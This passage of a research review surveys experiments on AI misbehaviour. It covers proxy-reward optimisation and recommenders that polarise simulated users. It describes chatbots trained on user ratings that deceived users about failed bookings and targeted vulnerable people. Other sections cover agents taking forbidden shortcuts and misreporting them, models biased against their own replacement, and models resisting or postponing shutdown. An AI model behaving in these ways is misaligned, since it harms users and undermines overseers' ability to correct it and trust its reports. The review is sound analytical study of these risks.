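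The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to achieve it. If each outcome is achievable one time in a million, the designer needs to identify about a million safe outcomes before at least one is likely to be achievable.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits, so the result depends almost entirely on attainability.

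| Attainability | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 290 bytes |
| 1 in 1 million | about 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 1 trillion | about 290 gigabytes |

At one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a 50,000-word book stored as plain text. Each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could afford. At one in a billion, it would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

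Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the coding agent, suggesting that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much easier than describing one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes about 7 bits, however long its description. With a threshold of 0.5, *b* would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the expression to reach a terabyte. Their conclusion that the information is prohibitive therefore depends on extremely small values of *p* or *b*, neither of which they measure.

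### Whether preferences generalise

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned the designer dislikes a blackout on Monday would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The same formula applies, but *p* is now the chance that the agent can achieve an outcome in the most attainable group.

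They argue that grouping needn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. Suppose a group contains a million similar outcomes. If they are all possible or all impossible together, with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the group's attainability is still one in a million and the bound doesn't change. If each outcome instead has its own independent one-in-a-million chance, the agent can achieve at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes presumably lie between these two cases. Some broad groups also seem easy to achieve. If "the agent switches itself off and the grid carries on as before" counts as one safe group, a capable agent can probably achieve it almost everywhere, and the theorem then requires very little information.

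Language models already contain a great deal of information about human values from their training text. A reward model built on one doesn't start from nothing, which makes 290 kilobytes seem less formidable. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts information about the designer's preferences however it reaches the proxy. However, the information has to be in the proxy. A coding agent may be able to explain why blackouts are bad while its objective only counts power cuts and passed tests. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a proxy can contain far more than 290 kilobytes of information about people's preferences and still be wrong about the outcomes that a powerful optimiser would find.

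### When limited optimisation beats none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit above zero on how much information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit gives a better average result than the contemporary value when optimised with the right amount of pressure. The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually work.

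The agent starts by choosing at random among those policies. A little optimisation pressure makes it slightly more likely to choose those with high proxy scores. In the proof, the proxy is a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. Since the noise doesn't favour good or bad policies overall, the fraction of true reward makes a small enough shift towards high-scoring policies increase the true reward on average.

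The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a developer's own proxy may not be one. A reward model that systematically gives higher scores to invented citations has a different kind of error, and if its errors favour worse answers from the start, even slight optimisation will do harm. The theorem also doesn't specify a minimum size for the improvement or a way to find the right amount of pressure. In practice, developers limit pressure by stopping training early or keeping a model close to its original version.

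### The case for a general limit

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. They observe that trained models never fully satisfy their objectives, because networks are finite, data are incomplete and training stops short of the best solution. The objectives also fail to capture what developers want. For systems meant to satisfy complex human preferences, they think the objective can diverge from those preferences in so many ways that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default". Since nobody can write the true goal down mathematically, nobody can calculate in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. They add that instrumental convergence would lead a capable agent to resist correction, which could make the harm irreversible. They propose stopping training early or restricting model capacity.

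The claim about the default is the weakest step. Not knowing how common large errors are doesn't show that they are common, and the argument about many directions is plausible but includes no estimate of their frequency. Imperfect training can also sometimes be a protection, at least when the shortfall comes from early stopping, which deliberately leaves a model further from the best score on its objective. Marklund and colleagues also note that a deployed system with frozen parameters is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective, and they leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

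Developers cannot know where to set a limit on optimisation if they cannot predict when more of it will start to lower the true score. They might set the limit so low that they forgo large benefits, or set it too high. They can instead check the model against better judges during training and stop when its true score begins to fall, much as researchers use a gold model to find the peak. This approach works for errors the judges can recognise and for harm that people can undo. The argument for setting a limit in advance is strongest when the judges would miss the errors and the harm would be permanent, as with an agent that has altered the simulator its operators use to check it.

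## Experiments on whether trained systems learn to change simulated users

A streaming service can record what its customers watch, but it can't observe what they would have come to like if it had recommended something else. With simulated users, researchers can run both cases and compare them. They can also look up each user's preferences, which nobody can do with real people. But they have to decide how the simulated users respond to recommendations, so the results don't show how easily the same training method would influence real people.

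Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news site that recommends inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away, or make the remaining readers keener on such articles. Either change can make clicks easier to predict. Such a shift can happen by accident, so the experiments have to show that training favours systems that cause more of it.

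### Two small tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tiny problems where a learner can improve its later scores by accepting a worse score now. The problems are so simple that if a learner ignores this opportunity, it is probably because its training hides the incentive, not because the task is too hard.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the other number perfectly predictable in the next.

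The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training counts only the current reward, so the learner should defect, and it passes the test if it does. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which myopic training was supposed to prevent.

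Learners trained with ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the objective. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The learners now often failed both tests, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

This is partly because the copying step, like the monthly copying of traffic forecasters, can reward behaviour that pays off over several rounds. In support of this, Krueger and colleagues found that a different outer method, which adjusts learners to raise their total reward over an interval, caused failures only when the interval was longer than one round. But population-based training caused failures even when copying took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that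 cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selecting on a single round's reward can then still favour cooperators.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner that uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action brings. A Q-learner that usually repeats its last action mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so it may not learn that defecting is better in every individual round. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time even though its training counted only the current reward. This happened only when the researchers gave it a false memory of a bad result from defecting and started it in the cooperative state. Otherwise it always learned to defect. Training a learner only on current reward therefore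 doesn't guarantee that it will act as if it ignores the future, though for Q-learning this failure seems to need unusual conditions.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round, so a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains no advantage over its competitors. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. With context swapping, no Q-learner still cooperated most of the time.

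### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click and chose one for the top position. Readers of that type then became more interested in the chosen type of article, and more likely to return if the article interested them. They trained 20 networks at a time, with and without a step that regularly copied the most accurate ones, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

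Copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the readership and the readers' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The readership typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

A more accurate network might change readers more just because it is better at finding articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the networks trained with copying caused more change than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that copying favoured networks that changed the audience, as well as networks that predicted better. But the researchers built the readers' responses into the simulation, and the pattern held only when the reader types started out about equally common and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

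Context swapping didn't work here. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the news service become different over time, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. This is a serious weakness, because real audiences differ from the start.

### A recommender that polarises its users

The news service's networks learned only to predict clicks, and the copying step made longer-term effects matter. A reinforcement-learning recommender can be rewarded directly for clicks over a whole session, so it can gain from changing its users without a copying step. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make from the same training in a world where recommendations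 don't affect preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. When the recommender shows a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side, the user on average becomes more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

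Suppose each article from the opposing side raises the chance that the user clicks on an article from their own side by a tenth of its current value. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, it gets fewer than one click from those on average, but they raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to the 75% limit. If the other 23 articles are left-wing, they then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

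The trained recommender learned such a strategy. With left-wing users, it tested their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and showed mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whose preferences didn't respond to recommendations. It also used the three-stage strategy on four users who weren't in its training.

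Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude alternative that chooses sources at random for ten articles and then sticks to the one with the most clicks per article. The alternative earned similar rewards. They infer that the recommender learned to tamper even though other policies with similar rewards were available. But the alternative's ten random choices include about three articles from the opposing side, which also polarise the user. A recommender that can't polarise anyone would be a better comparison.

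Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best available strategy. Their result therefore shows that tampering increases the system's reward in this simulated world, and that a method able to find the best strategy will learn to tamper. Commercial systems mostly use deep neural networks, which might settle on a harmless strategy that is good enough. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with such a network.

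A company could also reward tampering on purpose. In the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to shift users' political beliefs, including one meant to polarise users and one meant to depolarise them. Sparr presents this as a possible future misuse and doesn't claim that anyone is doing it.

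### Estimating a shift before deployment

Ideally, developers would find out how a recommender changes preferences before they release it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict this from records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. They train a network to estimate a user's next preferences from the user's history, then predict the user's choice by assuming that people tend to choose what they like. To predict the recorded choices well, the network has to learn how preferences change. The researchers can then let a new recommender make suggestions to a simulated user, add each predicted choice to the history, and see how the simulated user's preferences change.

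They tested the method on simulated users so they could check its estimates against the users' true preferences. These users gradually adopt whatever preferences they expect to be convenient, given the content on offer. After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the exact rule for how they changed. It also estimated well how preferences would drift under a recommender that had produced none of its training data.

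The researchers then trained several recommenders and scored the items that users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| What the recommender optimises | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
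| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimised long-term engagement scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, but it changed those preferences so much that the items it chose had no value by the users' starting preferences. The recommender that optimised only immediate engagement also changed users' preferences, though less. Hiding the incentive to change people therefore doesn't stop a system from changing them as a side effect.

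The penalty adds the other two scores to the recommender's objective. It kept users much closer to both comparison points but reduced long-term engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

In practice, users' true preferences are hidden, so a developer would have to train and judge a recommender using the estimated users. A penalised recommender trained this way still did well when the researchers tested it against the true preferences. The estimates were less reliable for recommenders without a penalty. Judged by the preferences users would have under random recommendations, one of these had an estimated score of 1.48 but a true score of −1.83. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, so they may help a developer choose between recommenders, but they could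 make a harmful one look acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so a recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers say real settings may not have this property, and that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

### Why the baseline is a value judgement

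To judge whether a recommender has changed someone too much, we need to decide what to compare the person with. Suppose a man who likes cookery videos starts using a video service and a year later mostly watches chess. The service now gives him little of value by his starting preferences, but serves him well by his current ones. His click record is the same whichever preferences we use. Most people would judge the change by what they think is good for him. They would be untroubled by the change to chess, but would object if the service had led him to gambling. If he had started with gambling and ended with chess, they would probably judge the service by his later preferences.

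Carroll and colleagues list a few preference changes they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspicious, to try to avoid defining good changes. One baseline is no change at all, which they call very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other is "natural" change, which would ideally be how preferences developed in someone who could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences changed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use random recommendations as an approximation. But random recommendations reflect whatever is in the catalogue, so if nine tenths of the videos are celebrity gossip, a drift towards gossip will count as natural.

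The researchers made another judgement by giving equal weight to current engagement and the two comparisons. They describe this as hedging their bets, and argue that ordinary recommenders also involve a judgement, because they treat changes in preference as neither good nor bad.

A penalty may also give a system a reason to resist changes that people would welcome. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often favour having no incentive, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A recommender penalised when someone's tastes move away from where they started might avoid showing that person a persuasive documentary. Some researchers have proposed objectives that ignore how recommendations affect preferences. These objectives would avoid this problem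 but still allow accidental changes.

### Language models trained on simulated feedback

A developer might train a chatbot on its users' ratings because they are free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how this could affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already received safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

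The experiments used four settings. In the first, users seek therapy for problems such as drinking or gambling, and give good ratings when the chatbot supports the harmful habit. In the second, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. In the third, users are considering a risky action for the first time. In the fourth, users ask political questions.

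Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It encouraged people to continue harmful habits, left out the drawbacks of risky actions, and agreed with extreme political views. In one therapy conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for her gambling by selling medicine from work.

Only some of this behaviour changes the user. In the therapy setting, the conversation lasts one turn and the chatbot is rewarded for telling people what they already want to hear. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes. The setting with risky actions comes closer to influence, because the chatbot's advice makes users more likely to take the action, and a good experience then leads them to rate the rest of the conversation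 more highly.

The researchers also mixed susceptible users with others who gave good ratings for sound advice. In the therapy setting, notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

To test whether the chatbot relied on the word "gullible" to identify susceptible users, Williams and colleagues replaced it with an arbitrary difference, making susceptible users like red and the others like blue. With half the users susceptible, the chatbot learned to target those who liked red, and did so faster than before. The researchers suggest that the original descriptions may have made it more careful. When they removed every difference from the opening messages, so that the chatbot could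 tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A chatbot that identifies vulnerable people less accurately may therefore harm more of the people who aren't vulnerable.

Some of the trained chatbots wrote out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often endorsed deceiving the user for that purpose. It is weak evidence that the chatbots intended to manipulate anyone, because the researchers had used an extreme prompt to obtain detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The difference in how the chatbots treated the two groups is much stronger evidence that training had taught them to respond to susceptibility.

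### Safeguards that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's results on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

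The tests were poor at finding the problem. Scores often barely changed even after training in which every user was susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, scores were no different from the original model's. This is unsurprising, since the test questions don't contain the signs of susceptibility that set off the behaviour.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that trained the chatbot against the removed conversations. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these remarks,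 although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. Its training data contained only borderline cases the filter had judged acceptable, and it apparently generalised from those to worse behaviour. Checking each conversation separately may therefore not be enough when thousands of slightly bad examples all push the chatbot in the same direction.

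### How far the results extend

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the experiment used a different training method and gave similar results, though training was slower and less reliable. The finding therefore does not depend on one model or one training method. But the same team ran all these checks with the same kind of simulated users, and all the models are small by current standards.

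The chatbots learned harmful behaviour even though their training conversations lasted only one or two turns, because an immediate thumbs-up for bad advice is enough incentive. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten turns, which might have allowed slower and subtler influence. This didn't noticeably increase the harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what better methods would do.

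The settings made harm more likely, since the booking tool always failed and users who took a risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that a few susceptible users are enough, which makes the overall realism of the simulation less important. This is a good reply to the objection that most people would never reward such advice. But they still assume that the vulnerable minority reward harmful advice consistently enough for the model to learn the pattern amid everyone else's ratings, and only data from real users could show whether they do.

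## Experiments on instrumental behaviour in language-model agents

The chatbots trained on simulated feedback could only write to their users. A language-model agent can also run commands, spend a budget and change files, so it has more ways to gain resources or keep itself running. Researchers can give such an agent a task and access to a useful but forbidden option, then count how often it takes that option. The count is hard to interpret because an agent that ignores a shutdown notice might be protecting its ability to finish the task, or it might have understood its instructions to mean that it should finish before shutting down.

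### Forbidden shortcuts in routine computer work

To separate these explanations, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven small computer workspaces with the kinds of files, tools and policy documents an office assistant might use. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can reduce the team's usage and request an extension, or it can use a shortcut and take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, it has to roll out software during a maintenance period, or finish an analysis on a machine that is about to be retired. The prompt describes the job but doesn't mention the shortcut. The researchers score what the agent did to the workspace, regardless of the reasons it gave.

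Some of the shortcuts, such as evading shutdown or acquiring resources, are standard examples of instrumental goals. For comparison, the researchers also include shortcuts that are just convenient ways to break a rule.

Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task, three times per version, and agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The counts for each version can be calculated from the reported totals and differences.

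| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

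The overall rate combines different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the policy allowed the shortcut. Where the policy clearly forbade it and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose to 17.6%.

The two versions that permit the shortcut give the best evidence that usefulness matters. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. If they had taken it merely because it was available and allowed, they would have done so about equally often in both versions. Ward and colleagues test for intention in a similar way, by checking whether an agent would still choose an action if the action made no difference to the outcome.

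Higher stakes had almost no effect. This fits Carlsmith's point that an agent compares a forbidden plan with its best legitimate alternative. If the legitimate route works, making the task more important gives the agent no reason to leave it, but blocking that route removes the alternative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that getting past the obstacle in the blocked version also takes some skill, so the rate there partly reflects ability.

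Most of the cases came from two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, though zero cases in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. In the cloud-credit task with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 were both 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that finance could reconcile the accounts later.

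Three language models reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the task. One of the reviewers, Kimi K2.6, was also among the ten models tested. In 74 of the confirmed cases, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant policy or its limits. Ignorance of the rule is therefore an unlikely explanation for most cases, although opening a document doesn't show that a model understood it. A few agents misdescribed what they had done, including one that called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". But the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against users, and most of the agents seem to have got stuck and then used whatever worked.

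In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three worst tasks with the official route blocked. Each of three simple changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report obstacles, stating the specific limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to record that it was stuck. The last seems especially practical because it lets an agent finish properly without succeeding at the task.

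Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that Hopman and colleagues (2026) also found low rates of similar behaviour in realistic scenarios, and that these rates were highly sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged agency.

### Judging one's own replacement

A model's advice can also reveal a bias towards keeping itself in use. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) show a model the test scores of two AI systems, tell it that it is the installed one, and ask whether the company should switch to the other. They then repeat the question with the same scores, but tell the model that it is the proposed replacement. Either answer can be reasonable, since switching has costs, but the model's role shouldn't affect its answer. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the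 installed system when told it is that system, but recommends switching when told it is the replacement.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning had the highest, 77.7%. The rate didn't steadily rise or fall with capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3%, and its successor GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3%.

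A model that chose by coin toss each time would score 25%, so the lower scores are hard to interpret by themselves. But such a model would also argue against its own role in 25% of scenarios, and Migliarini and colleagues found that the models they tested did this extremely rarely. The reversals therefore depend on the role and can't be mere noise.

Reversals were most common when the newcomer was only slightly better. Models in the installed role mentioned switching costs and operational risks that weren't in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs when they were in the newcomer's role. More reasoning usually lowered the rate. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% on the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% on the highest. A direct instruction to accept replacement reduced one Qwen model's rate from 76.6% to 32.1%.

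The researchers also asked models to compare the systems without giving them a role. When the newcomer was only slightly better, gpt-oss-20b usually preferred to keep the installed system. In those cases, its answer in the newcomer's role was the one that differed from its neutral answer. "Self-preservation" is a poor name for favouring the newcomer in that role, because the newcomer isn't yet running. For the models with the highest rates overall, however, answers in the newcomer's role were closer to the neutral ones, and most of the inconsistency came from the installed role.

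A low rate can also hide a tendency to defer. When Migliarini and colleagues used real product names and published test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with weaker scores. Its consistency may have come mainly from this tendency. Because the models only gave advice, the test can't show whether a model with a high rate would act to prevent its replacement.

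### Requests to stop in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents would comply with a request to stop partway through a job. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted the request, and observed how a model responded. The recordings came from 50 bug-fixing tasks, 50 command-line tasks and 50 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Testing seven models with six wordings of the request and ten interruption points per recording produced 63,000 responses.

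A model in this test can respond to a stop request by stopping, postponing, refusing, or having the surrounding software check the request's digital signature. Models failed to stop in 0.8% of responses on the bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developer sessions. The signature check matters because a coding agent may find fake instructions in the files it reads and should ignore them. Biyani and colleagues therefore also ran the test without the check, and separately planted 32 fake stop requests per model in task files. These are the results for the command-line tasks.

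| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, Fable 5 looks like one of the more resistant models, but it always stopped on these tasks when it could verify the request, and it was among the least likely to stop for fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. A shutdown test that gives a model no way to verify that a request comes from its operator therefore partly measures how suspicious the model is. The comparison between the first two columns is rough, because the runs without the check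 used only one interruption point per task and wording.

Some models carried on even after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. Such cases make up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, but less than 1% of all responses in any of the three sets. Some of these models gave unfinished work as their reason, while others seem to have misunderstood. When Kimi K3 was warned that the budget was nearly gone and ordered to stop, it took this as a reason to apply its fix quickly. Among the developer-session failures for which the researchers classified a reason, 18.5% were cases where the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a slip than resistance.

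The test begins only when the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would therefore get a perfect score if it had persuaded its operator never to send one.

### How much ambiguous instructions explain

Much of the debate about shutdown resistance concerns an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to answer later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

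An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When they made the priority clear and explained how to comply, all three models they tested stopped resisting, even when told that a newer system would replace them. The models also always complied if the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths, which is hard to explain if they wanted to survive for its own sake. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted clearer instructions most.

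Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He argues that the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe, because it covers a single task in which continuing does no serious harm, and because most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one of the thirteen models.

The later tests partly support the reply. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took 14 shortcuts under vague policies and 4 under clear ones. In ShutdownMod, most models were more likely to continue when they couldn't verify the request to stop. But clear instructions didn't eliminate the behaviour. Agents still took forbidden shortcuts after opening the policy, and some models continued after confirming that an order to stop was genuine.

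The reply gives good reason to doubt that the models had a lasting drive to survive. But a model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its maths is still pursuing an instrumental goal, even without such a drive. Safety depends on whether instructions reliably override such reasoning. They did for shutdown in the DeepMind experiments. However, an instruction about shutdown doesn't cover what an agent should do about another team's credits, and developers can't anticipate every action that would help an agent with its task but that it shouldn't take.

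### What research on apes suggests about these tests

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They recall that the chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

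Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was blind, so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack proper controls and compare a model with perfect behaviour, even though any model makes some mistakes. One study of chess counted unexpected moves among a model's attempts to cheat, but such a move may just be a bad one. Without a clear theory of what counts as scheming, a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. For example, nobody would worry if a model was told to recommend one dessert, learned that another was better, and wavered between them. Summerfield and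 colleagues argue that wavering between a maths task and a shutdown command may be the same behaviour.

Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which attribute human motives to models. They compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

The 2026 tests largely avoid the problem with anecdotes because they report rates over many runs. *Instrumental Choices* also has strong controls, since each version of a task changes a particular condition. The role-swap test and ShutdownMod would benefit from a harmless comparison like the one with desserts. For the role-swap test, researchers could ask a model to represent the maker of one of two databases and see whether it argues as inconsistently as it does about its own replacement. For ShutdownMod, they could interrupt an agent with a request to switch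 to another task. If it ignored that request as often as it ignores a shutdown request, the failures would reflect a general reluctance to abandon work rather than a special resistance to shutdown.

The terms used to describe models' behaviour remain a problem. Migliarini and colleagues use "tribalism" for models favouring newer products from their own company, although they say their scores measure choices, not motives. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are more careful about causes, but for brevity they use "instrumental convergence behaviour" even for shortcuts that the thesis doesn't strictly cover.

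Summerfield and colleagues argue that without repetition, nobody can tell a tendency from an accident. This is their reply to the possible objection that a single example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. An example can show that a model is capable of something, which is often worth knowing. But a developer deciding whether a clearer policy will fix the problem needs to know how often the problem occurs with and without that policy.

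### Models that recognise a test

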